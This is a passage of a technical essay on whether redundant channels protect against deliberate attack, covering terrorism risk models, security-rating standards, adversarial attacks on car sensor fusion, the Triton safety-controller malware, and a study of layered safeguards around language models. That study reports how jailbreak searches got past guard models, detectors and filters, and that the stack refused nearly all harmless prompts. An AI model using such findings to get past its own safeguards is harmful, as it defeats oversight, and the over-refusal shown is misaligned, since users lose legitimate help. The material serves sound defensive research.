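The dispute was sharpest over the 2006 DHS bioterrorism assessment, which compared 28 biological agents using an event tree, a diagram that follows a possible attack through successive stages with a probability on every branch. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' own decisions. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objected that the tree represented deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on the damage each option would do. It recommended exploring models in which terrorists choose what serves their objectives.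 One of its proposals was to replace the probabilities at each terrorist decision with a choice of the most damaging option.

An event tree averages the damage over the options that experts think the attacker might pick, rather than taking the maximum. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, therefore warn that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards may underestimate the risk and can change which risks rank highest.

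An appendix to the committee's report shows how this can affect a decision. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, have the defender invest first, the attacker observe the investment and choose the most damaging attack, and the defender then respond with whatever the investment has paid for. In their numerical example, two of the affordable defences leave the following damage, in arbitrary units, before any emergency response:

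| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second defence | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose experts put the chances of the three attacks at 10%, 45% and 45%. The first defence then looks better, with an expected damage of 6.4 against 7.35. But an attacker who sees the first defence will choose attack 1 and do 10 units of damage, while the second defence limits the damage to 8. With the best emergency response, the worst cases are 9 for the first defence and 6.5 for the second, so the second is the better choice under Brown and colleagues' model.

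Their model assumes that attackers can see large investments and want exactly what the defender wants to avoid. The committee argued that the second assumption is conservative, because an attacker with other aims would do less damage than the model predicts. But the assumption may still lead a defender to spend heavily against an attack nobody wants to carry out.

### The case for stating a probability anyway

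Littlewood and Strigini had already answered the objection that attacks aren't random. They compare it with the old claim that systematic software failures have no probability. They argue that "deliberate" likewise describes the mechanism behind an intrusion, not the sequence of intrusions the owner experiences. The attacker knows what they are planning, but the owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, and probability is the usual way to express that uncertainty.

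The probability of a deliberate attack is a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat a one-off attack thousands of times and count the outcomes. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the average time to the first successful intrusion as one measure of security. They limit it to new kinds of intrusion, because once attackers have found a hole they may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. They also ask what people who reject probability mean when they call a system "sufficiently" secure.

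They concede that estimation is hard, and much harder for some attackers than for others. Recreational vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour often succeed. Statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. But an analyst may still be able to show that one design beats another over a wide range of values, without knowing the true value.

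Ezell and colleagues defend expert estimates on the practical grounds that governments already act on intelligence judgements, and words convey those judgements badly. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department understood something much lower. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour down to 20 to 80. Stating the odds as numbers would at least have exposed the disagreement.

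They also point out that it is easier to compare the probabilities of two attacks than to estimate either one. An expert who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may be confident that a bomb made with stolen medical material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device. To account for attackers who adapt, the analyst can estimate probabilities for the present defences and reassess them when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and adapted to it, so they would show the revised risks alongside the baseline.

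DHS backed this position by commissioning a literature review and polling seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other approaches. The poll is weak evidence because the specialists were judging a paper by Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who also summarized the results. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, one of the five, was still arguing for quantified risk analysis in a 2025 report for the Hoover Institution, with managing cyberattack risk as one of her examples.

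Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They added that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, so a counterexample rules out any claim that the product formula always ranks risks properly. It doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, which neither side measured.

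### One probability for each defence

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Wyss, who argues against basing security decisions on the probability of attack, accepts that an analyst can always compute one as a statement of belief. Ezell and colleagues, who defend such probabilities, accept that analysts must reassess them after every change in the defences. Neither position justifies estimating the probability once and holding it fixed while comparing designs.

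Adversarial risk analysis makes the probability of each attack depend on the defence. In the version described in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019), the defender works out how probable each attack would be under each possible defence, calculates the expected result for every pair of attack and defence, and averages over the attacks separately for each defence. In the example with three attacks, the defender might give attack 1 a 70% chance under the first defence but only 10% under the second. The attacker's choice remains uncertain, but it is no longer treated as independent of the defence. The defender needs a separate set of probabilities for each defence, and the quality of the answer depends on them.

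An engineer therefore can't estimate the probability of attack for a plant with one channel and reuse it for the plant with two. If attackers can learn about the second channel, adding it may deter some of them, send others to a different plant and lead the rest to prepare an attack on both channels. Comparative judgements don't help much either, because an engineer who knows that one attack is more likely than another still doesn't know whether successful attacks make up more or less than one demand in 240.

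### Measuring difficulty instead

According to Wyss, an attack on a particular facility occurs only if a person or group wants the outcome, finds a workable weakness, acquires the tools and skills, accepts the costs and the risk of failure, and prefers this target to every other opportunity they know of. A new technology, a leak or better security elsewhere can suddenly change any of these conditions. He therefore finds estimates of attack probability useful for short-term decisions based on current intelligence, such as where to send guards this week, but not for investments that have to last for decades.

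For long-term decisions, Wyss ranks attack scenarios by how difficult they are and how much harm they would do. Difficulty includes the number of participants, the need for insiders, the rarity of the equipment, and how precisely the attackers must coordinate different tasks. Wyss treats difficulty as a property of the target, which makes it easier to estimate than an attacker's intentions. *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*, by Wyss, Clem and colleagues, bases its measure on the scenario that is most advantageous to the adversary. A defender who blocks one scenario may therefore gain nothing if another is both easier and more harmful.

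This resembles the proposal to measure security by the effort needed for a breach. The best-known evidence for it comes from Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, who analysed experiments in which students tried to break into a computer system (*A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, 1997). They proposed that attackers first learn, then try standard attacks, and invent new ones when those run out. Breaches were much more frequent in the standard-attack phase, and the times between them fitted an exponential distribution. Engineers use this distribution for components with a constant failure rate λ, so a breach rate per hour of effort made sense for those attackers during that phase.

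The result supports Littlewood and Strigini's division. When many people try known techniques, breaches are statistically regular enough to have a rate. A search for a new input that defeats two channels together belongs to the innovative phase, and the students' data contain very little information about that phase.

### Safety levels and security levels

Industrial standards reflect the same split. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by probability, whereas IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Both use four levels:

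| Level | IEC 61508 safety integrity level: PFD | IEC 62443 security level: protection against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Casual or accidental violation |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Deliberate violation with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Deliberate violation with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
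| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | The same, with extended resources and high motivation |

Safety levels and security levels share a numbering scheme but don't measure the same thing. A safety function at level 3 should fail in fewer than one demand in 1,000, but security level 3 gives no failure probability for a control system. It specifies which attackers the protection is meant to stop, and the owner has to judge separately whether any stronger ones are interested.

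The levels also combine differently. If two elements are sufficiently independent and meet certain other conditions, IEC 61508 lets engineers rate the pair one level higher against systematic faults than either element alone. The definitions in IEC 62443 don't imply the same, because an attacker with level 3 means may get past two barriers that each stop a level 2 attacker.

IEC 61508 mostly leaves security to other standards. It requires a threat analysis where malicious action is foreseeable, followed by a vulnerability analysis, and refers to IEC 62443 for guidance. Its PFD calculation has no term for an attack, so a SIL 3 certificate describes how the function behaves when no one is attacking it, even if the same plant has also passed a security assessment.

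### Rating an attack with several steps

Some standards rate individual attacks. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The evaluator adds the points for these five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. A total of up to 9 is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high".

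The points add up across factors, not across the steps of an attack. Suppose an attacker can blind a camera in a week, with an expert's skill, some restricted documents, easy access and specialised equipment, and that a LiDAR needs the same. These are made-up cases, scored with the published points:

| Factor | One channel | Two identical channels | Camera and LiDAR, separate attacks | Camera and LiDAR, one object |
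|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 15 (moderate) | 16 (moderate) | 21 (high) | 14 (moderate) |

An identical second channel adds only another week, or one point, because the expert who defeated the first is already available. Adding the scores of the two steps would wrongly give 30, well into "beyond high". Different sensors raise the score more, because the attacker needs experts in two fields and two kinds of specialised equipment. That gain disappears if one expert with ordinary equipment can spend a month designing a single object that defeats both sensors.

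ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers a similar points system as one way to rate how feasible an attack is. If several attack paths lead to the same harm, engineers can give the harm the rating of the most feasible path. In this example, that path uses the single object, so the car scores slightly worse than a car with one channel, despite having two. This is a reason to check the estimates, because anything that defeats both channels also defeats each of them, so the rating for one channel should have been no higher than 14.

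EVITA, a European research project on in-car security, converts the points into a rank from 1 to 5, which it calls an attack probability. An attack that needs several steps gets the lowest rank among them, which is that of the hardest step. Where the attacker has alternatives, EVITA uses the highest rank. If these ranks were real probabilities, the rule for necessary steps would be the upper Fréchet bound.

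Rating an attack by its hardest step ignores the work on the other steps. If an attacker can complete k steps one at a time, this error is limited, because the total effort is at most k times that of the hardest step. In the earlier example, an attacker could defeat the two layers one after the other in 2,000 tries, and the hardest step gives 1,000. When one try has to defeat both layers at once, the rule can understate the protection badly, but this is safer than overstating it. In the example with separate attacks on a camera and a LiDAR, the rule gives "moderate" where a rating of the whole attack gives "high".

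All these ratings depend on what is publicly known. Wyss argues that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood, which is plausible for a team that has to storm a guarded building but less so for a design that one person can publish. Once instructions for the single object are online, an attacker with moderate skills might need a day and no restricted documents, and the score would fall from 14 to 4.

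## What have experiments on attacked redundant channels measured?

Ratings of attack difficulty rest on judgements about what attackers can do. Researchers can check some of these judgements by attacking redundant systems, and have done so mainly with the sensors of automated cars and the safeguards around language models. A full test of the independence calculation would report how often an attack defeats each channel and how often it defeats all of them on the same demand, but few of the experiments report both.

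### One object against a camera and a LiDAR

In 2021, Cao and colleagues attacked the perception software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Each system uses one neural network for camera images, another for LiDAR data, and fixed rules to combine their detections. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if both networks missed the object. No combining rule could then recover it, so the attack's success rate is the joint failure rate of the two networks.

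They paired two LiDAR networks with two camera networks and placed an object seven metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded driving scenes. Seven metres is the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. They used only scenes in which the software always detected the normal object. Their attacker had full knowledge of the networks and reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car by moving the points on each surface about 3.4 cm on average. They then ran three further tests outside the recorded scenes:

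| Test | What had to fail | Failures with the normal object | Failures with the altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, cone and bench | Both networks | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Recorded scenes, toy car | Both networks | 0 of 100 | 91 to 97 of 100 |
| LiDAR on a real car, 75 cm cube | LiDAR network only | 15 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, cone | Both networks | 1 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
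| Miniature road, same cone, different LiDAR network | Both networks | 4 of 20 positions | 17 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drives, cone | Whole driving system (collision) | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Cao and colleagues also tested cones with random dents, which moved the surface by about the same average distance as the deliberate changes. Only 8% of the dented cones evaded both networks, compared with 100% of the designed ones, although the channels and scenes were the same or nearly the same. An engineer who estimated the risk from accidentally battered cones would have underestimated it by a factor of 12. A search that couldn't use gradients reached only 9%, despite trying twice as many designs per scene, which fits the earlier account of why guided search succeeds.

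Cao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75% when they used the toy cars against other fusion algorithms. That figure probably overstates how often an attacker would succeed against an unfamiliar car, because two LiDAR networks and two camera networks make only four pairs, and in eight of the 12 possible transfers the new pair shares a network with the pair the attack was designed for.

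The physical tests are weaker evidence of joint failure than their percentages suggest. The real-car drive that produced the 107 missed frames tested only the LiDAR, with an older network and a cube, because the team lost access to the vehicle before it could test the camera. The 108 frames were also taken in succession during a few passes, so they are not separate trials.

The miniature road test did use both sensors, a phone camera and a real LiDAR, with everything at about one-seventh scale. Eighteen successes in 20 positions are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. At full scale, all 20 positions would fit in a 40 cm square, 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour that first detected the cone at that distance could not stop in time anyway.

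In the simulation, Apollo drove along a single lane at 30 km/h towards the cone. According to the log, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, and the car never slowed. All 100 runs used the same lane and cone, and differed only in small variations of timing and path. The result comes close to the certainty predicted in the toy example for an informed attacker, but it concerns one demand repeated 100 times, so it doesn't give a failure rate for roads in general.

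Cao and colleagues also tested defences. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success from 100% to 66% without making the software miss normal cones, and retraining one camera network on altered objects cut it to 69%. Attackers who know about the smoothing can probably get around it, as others have done against image classifiers that use the same technique. The study didn't include a radar, a system that uses a neural network for fusion, or a complete attack on a moving car.

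### Fusion networks and a third sensor

Other researchers have attacked systems that combine sensor data inside a neural network, and found that they didn't always need to defeat both sensors. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, made a camera–LiDAR network miss real objects and report false ones by altering only the camera image. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) reports that adding camera images even made a detector more vulnerable than one using LiDAR alone, because most successful attacks worked through the image features.

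A true one-out-of-two pair does at least as well as its better channel on any given demand, but a fusion network can do worse because it can learn to rely on the camera even when the LiDAR is right. The extra sensor improves average accuracy in ordinary driving but also gives the attacker another input to attack.

Attackers can also defeat camera-LiDAR fusion by falsifying only the LiDAR data. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that does this while keeping the false object consistent with the camera image. It worked against six perception designs, three that use LiDAR alone and three that fuse it with a camera, and required no inside knowledge of any of them. Three specialised defences against false LiDAR data failed to detect it.

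Cao and colleagues had suggested that a radar might make their attack harder, but doubted that it would stop it. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on a real car that carried a LiDAR, a camera and a radar. Two small, cheap objects of a single type continuously hid another vehicle from the car's perception system as the car drove towards it. They also attacked Baidu Apollo, where missing the vehicle could lead to a collision.

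Like Cao's team, Zhu and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion system. They also let the attacker pick the road, the background, the weather and the vehicle to hide, reasoning that a single success in a chosen place is enough to cause a crash or ruin a company's reputation. Their experiment therefore measures something close to the maximum over reachable demands. It doesn't predict how often the attack would succeed on other roads, and a low success rate there wouldn't contradict it.

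*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests fusion networks on recorded drives with eight simulated attacks on the camera and three on the radar, all by an attacker who doesn't know the networks' internals. Each test attacks only one sensor, so the results can show how well a network performs when its other sensor is intact, but they can't show how often both channels fail.

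### A phantom that appears in both sensors

A car can also fail by detecting an object that isn't there and braking hard in traffic. The fusion rule has the opposite effect on this failure. An attacker needs only one false report if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, but must make both sensors report an object in the same place at the same time if the car requires them to agree.

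Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested that second, harder attack. They put matching false cars or pedestrians into the camera and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes, and the software accepted the false objects as real in 342 scenes (85.5%). It accepted 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians. The attacker knew how such systems align their sensors but not the network's internals.

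Khan and Hasan edited the recorded data to imitate what a successful attack on each sensor would produce, so no false signal reached a physical sensor. Their false objects came from real cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the same dataset, so it is unsurprising that a detector trained on such objects recognised them. On a road, the attacker would have to produce both signals within about a tenth of a second of each other, while the car moves and sunlight interferes. The 85.5% is the chance of success after the attacker has done all of this.

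It is also unclear how much the camera mattered. Khan and Hasan describe their target as a fusion system built on PointPillars, but their survey, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), lists PointPillars among the detectors that use only LiDAR data. The experiment's table of results gives success rates by type of object, not by sensor. To show that agreement between the sensors fooled the system, they would need to compare the joint attack with false LiDAR data alone. The experiment is better evidence that false LiDAR data can create phantoms, which other researchers had already shown, than it is for the claim about redundancy.

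The survey indicates how thin the evidence is. It covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on automated cars' perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and sorts them into 20 methods. Only a few examine sensor fusion, which the survey calls the least examined attack surface, and testing in real-world conditions is limited. The earlier survey of 59 attacks shows a similar imbalance. Khan, Islam and Hasan illustrate the gap with the same kind of simulated phantom, so the survey and the experiment are not independent evidence that fusion is weak.

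### Attacks that failed on commercial cars

Published attacks mostly succeed, partly because failed attacks make less interesting papers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) helps correct for this by reporting tests of attacks from the academic literature against the traffic-sign recognition of cars on sale in the United States. The tested systems account for at least a third of those sold there. Of 30 combinations of attack and target, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.7%.

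The two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The 6.7% is therefore the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a given attempt succeeds. These systems behaved like the toy channels, so an attacker with the right car can find a working combination in an afternoon and expect it to work again. The paper therefore warns that some commercial systems from major brands can be much more vulnerable than the academic models.

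An attacker without that opportunity does badly. The 6.7% transfer rate is far below Cao and colleagues' 75%, which fits the suspicion that attacks transfer more easily between open-source networks with shared components than to an unknown product. But sign recognition is a single function, not a redundant pair, so the low rate doesn't show that a second sensor provided any protection.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

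Developers of language models also rely on redundancy. They place several safeguards around a model, hoping that one will catch a harmful request that another misses. Security guides widely recommend this, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) says that nobody had measured whether any two such safeguards fail on different inputs.

Their August 2026 study put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model released in 2023:

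- a guard model, which is a second language model that judges whether a prompt or a reply is harmful;
- two detectors that read the protected model's internal activations, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle;
- two filters that look for unusual text, one based on how likely the model finds each word and one on surface features;
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
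- a vote over the model's answers to several garbled copies of the prompt.

An attack succeeds only if every layer lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer, so the stack is a one-out-of-seven arrangement. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times for each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, giving 300 attempts per arrangement. The attacker knew which defence it faced. An automated grader classified the answers as harmful or not.

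They separate three quantities that earlier discussions had run together:

- **Shared vulnerability of requests.** The attacker searches for a separate prompt against each layer. Do the same harmful requests get past all of them?
- **Joint failure on one prompt.** Both layers receive the same prompt. Does it defeat both? This corresponds to the shared failure region.
- **Failure of the assembled stack.** The attacker searches against the complete system. How often does it give way?

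None of these measurements determines the others. Suppose an attacker gets the same 70 requests past layer A and layer B, using different prompts for each layer. If each layer blocks every prompt written for the other, the attacker has not yet found one prompt that defeats both. A search for prompts that defeat both layers might succeed for all 70 requests, or for none.

### What the layers had in common

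Excluding the guard model, the correlation between any two layers' failures on the 100 requests was between 0.49 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that exactly the same requests got past both. Two separate runs of the attack on the bare model, with no safeguards, correlated at 0.62. No pair of layers exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the scatter of the measurements, so these correlations don't show that the layers share weaknesses.

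When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation between layers fell by 71%, so most of the association came from the requests themselves. Easy requests play the same role here as hard demands do in the difficulty function from the software experiments.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran every layer on the same 800 prompts, the final prompts from all their searches. The guard model blocked 786, the middle activation detector 30, the surface filter seven, and the word-likelihood filter and early activation detector none. On these prompts, the two layers that blocked nothing had a correlation of exactly 1, the most extreme common-cause failure possible, because both passed on whatever the unprotected model produced. They therefore recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison.

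A block rate can also overstate how much a detector helps. On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle detector blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts. This hardly changed the final outcomes, because almost all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### What the assembled stack let through

The measured failure rates can be set against three ways of predicting them. One multiplies the layers' own failure rates, as if they were independent. Another counts the requests that defeated every layer when the attacker faced each one separately. The last takes the failure rate of the best single layer. The multiplied figures below come from the single-layer rates averaged over the three repeats:

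| Layers | Rates multiplied | Requests that beat every layer separately | Best single layer | Assembled stack, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two activation detectors | 55% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Surface filter and vote | 48% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 14% | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

For the six layers without the guard, the independence calculation is too optimistic by a factor of four. (It gives 13% when it uses the rates from a single repeat instead of the average.) Counting the requests that beat every layer gives 47%, which is much closer to the measured 57% because it keeps the effect of difficult requests, but is still too low.

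Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this shortfall to interactions between the layers. Luck in the search may explain much of it. With no safeguards, each run of the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, but not on exactly the same ones. With a correlation of 0.62, two runs both succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests. An analyst who mistook the two runs for two layers would predict a failure rate of 67% for a system with no defences, when the real rate is 74%. The shortfalls for the pairs in the table are about the same size. Whichever explanation is right, testing each layer separately and combining the results made the stack look safer than it was.

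The best single layer's failure rate was the most accurate predictor for every pair. Adding the second layer of a pair brought no measurable benefit, but all six layers together let through eight percentage points less than the best of them. Results for the six-layer stack were similar on Llama-2, where it failed on 6.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% predicted from the separate searches and 5.3% for its best layer.

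The stack's protection came with many false alarms. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the bare Vicuna model refused eight and the seven-layer stack refused 83. Of those 83, 23 were prompts that no single layer would have refused. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. Without the guard, the remaining six layers still refused 82% of the harmless counterparts and let through 57% of the attacks.

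### One strong layer and two kinds of search

In the table, almost all of the seven-layer stack's strength comes from the guard model. Alone it let through 3% of attacks, and the full stack let through 2%, a difference too small to measure with 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the single-layer tests with a different method of finding prompts. The original search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the new one tried only 24:

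| Defence | Attack success, long search | Attack success, short search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Word-likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over garbled copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The short search used a thirtieth of the effort and, as expected, did worse against everything except the guard. Against the guard it did six times better, which effort can't explain. The prompts it found were of a kind that the guard tended to accept.

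Under the short search, 81% of attempts against the guard failed, compared with 78% with no defence at all. This suggests that the guard added very little protection against that search, though the comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from separate searches. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that the guard is still useful. Judged by the long-search results alone, the guard would have seemed the only layer worth keeping.

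The results for another layer, the word-likelihood filter, depended even more on which attack was used. At the same setting, it blocked all 100 prompts from one standard attack and none of the 100 from the long search, so a failure probability for this filter is meaningful only for a specified attack.

On Llama-2, the full seven-layer stack withstood all 300 attempts. This puts the true attack success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for that search and that amount of effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed report finding no successful attack within the budget, which seems the right wording.

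The study covers two small models, one set of requests, and single prompts rather than longer conversations. It provides no direct evidence about the most capable models or the private safeguards of commercial services. The grader also made mistakes. One of the two researchers judged 618 of the hardest answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and called more of them harmful than the grader had, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

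### Where joint failure comes close to certain

Joint failure rates reached nearly 100% in the car experiments and ranged from 0% to 57% for the safeguard stacks. The attacker's knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the attackers knew the defences in both Cao and colleagues' tests and Alotaibi and Ahmed's. Knowing a defence only helps an attacker whose search can find a way past it. In the long search, the attacker knew all about the guard model and still rarely got through.

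Joint failure was closest to certain when no channel had much resistance to the kind of input the attacker could make. Both networks in Cao and colleagues' tests failed under small changes of shape. In the six-layer stack, most of the remaining resistance came from the model itself. The attack defeated the model on 74% of requests without any safeguards, and adding the six layers reduced that only to 57%.

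Where one channel did resist, joint failure stayed about as rare as that channel's own failures under the same attack. For the safeguards, a rough rule of thumb is therefore to estimate the stack's failure rate as that of its best layer under attack, instead of multiplying the layers' rates. This resembles the upper Fréchet bound, but uses failure rates from attacks in place of the rates from ordinary use that made β = 1 misleading. The stack can still fail more often than this estimate because the attacker searches afresh against the assembled stack, and the Llama-2 stack did slightly worse than its best layer. The strongest layer can also change with the attack, as the guard's result shows.

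The percentages from the two fields are also averages over different things, road scenes for Cao and colleagues and harmful requests for Alotaibi and Ahmed. A stack that fails on 2% of requests is a strong defence against an attacker who needs one particular answer, but a weak one against an attacker who would accept an answer to any of a hundred requests. Zhu and colleagues' attacker can similarly choose the road and the weather, so one repeatable success matters more to that attacker than the average.

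## What happened when redundant systems were attacked in service?

Attacks on systems in service leave patchier evidence than researchers' attacks on their own test systems, but they show what attackers do to redundancy outside a test. In 2017 intruders put malicious software, known as Triton, TRISIS or HatMan, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Since 2023, false satellite-navigation signals have misled airliners on busy routes.

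### Three processors, one program

A safety controller monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the process down when they pass a limit. It works separately from the control system that runs the plant. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon controllers, which have three main processors each.

According to Midnight Blue (2018), a security company that analysed the malware, the three processors share no clock, power regulation or circuitry. Each runs the control program separately, and they regularly compare their data and programs. If one has a different value for a signal, the controller uses the value the other two agree on. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security company Dragos, adds that the controller automatically removes from service a processor that disagrees with the others.

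In *Triconex Topical Report*, Kloer (2010) made the manufacturer's case for using this generation of controller in nuclear plants. He wrote that the triple design keeps the system running despite any single point of failure, because the controller raises an alarm, drops the faulty part and continues on two channels until somebody replaces the part. The qualification tests covered radiation, earthquakes, electromagnetic interference, power surges and static discharge. Engineers also injected faults into new hardware to check that the controller detected them. The report has a separate section on security, but its argument for redundancy is based on faults rather than attacks.

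All three processors run the same control program on the same standard firmware, the built-in software that executes it. Engineers write the control program on a workstation and download it to the controller, so one download changes what every processor executes. A key on the controller can block new programs during normal running, but on the attacked controllers it was set to allow them.

The intruders worked through the plant's networks until they could send the controllers a program of their own. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the malware let an attacker change a controller's memory and run any code, whatever the position of the key. The attackers altered the channels rather than choosing inputs, and had to do so only once per controller because a download reaches all three processors by design. The processors' separate clocks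 and power supplies therefore gave no protection.

### The mismatch that exposed the intruders

A US indictment unsealed in March 2022 accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part in the attack. The charges are unproven. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the malware caused a fault, which led the safety system to shut the refinery down twice. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the malware's use to June and August 2017.

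The best evidence about the cause comes from Mandiant, the security firm that responded to the incident. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes Mandiant's finding that the controllers shut down when "application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check". Midnight Blue reports the same cause second-hand. The FBI says that several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware. This is consistent with Mandiant's finding, but the FBI doesn't mention the processors. According to Mandiant, then, a mismatch between the redundant processors triggered the shutdown that exposed the intruders.

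Redundancy therefore failed as a barrier and worked as a detector. Which of the two an engineer gets depends on how the three copies of the program differ:

| State of the three copies | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chance fault corrupts one | One processor disagrees with two | The plant keeps running on the other two |
| An attacker alters all three identically | No difference | The attacker's program runs |
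| An attacker alters them, and they don't match | A failed validation check | Safe shutdown |

The plant was in the last row because the attackers made mistakes that they could have corrected. CISA tested a version of the malware with its known bugs fixed, and that version could run any code the testers chose on a controller. The malware also disabled one of the controller's checks on its own firmware, so an attacker who can alter the channels may be able to alter the detector too.

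The detector also depended on people to interpret its alarms. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes the first attempt, on a controller connected to sulphur recovery and burner management. The safety system detected the code and shut the refinery down within minutes. Several weeks later the intruders were still in the network and installing more software. The June shutdown was apparently a correct alarm that nobody traced to an attack, and maintenance staff may well have looked for a worn part instead. Only the investigation after the August shutdown revealed the malware. Even then, the FBI reports, the attackers got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

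### What still protected the plant

The intruders had also gained access to the ordinary control system. Midnight Blue sees that access and their repeated attempts to load particular control logic as a sign, but not proof, that they wanted to cause serious damage. Investigators recovered no destructive program.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes the US government's assessment that a degraded safety system won't by itself make a sound process malfunction, but could be very damaging in combination with an attack on the process. An intruder who secretly disables a safety controller can wait for the next ordinary emergency to cause harm, as in the indirect attacks that Gashi and colleagues describe, or can take control of the process too and cause harm without waiting.

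A plant may have protections besides its controllers, such as blast dampers, enclosures, parts designed to break first, alarms and emergency procedures. Midnight Blue lists these as reasons why a compromised safety controller doesn't automatically make a plant unsafe. They also make an attack harder, because the attacker must work out which physical conditions would get past all of them at that site. Dragos doubts that an attacker could learn enough to do this through network espionage alone.

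This limits how much of the work from one search attackers can reuse on other targets. The tool for loading code is reusable, and copies of it are public, but attackers have to learn the process again for each plant. In a fleet of identical cars, they can apply what they learn from one car to the rest.

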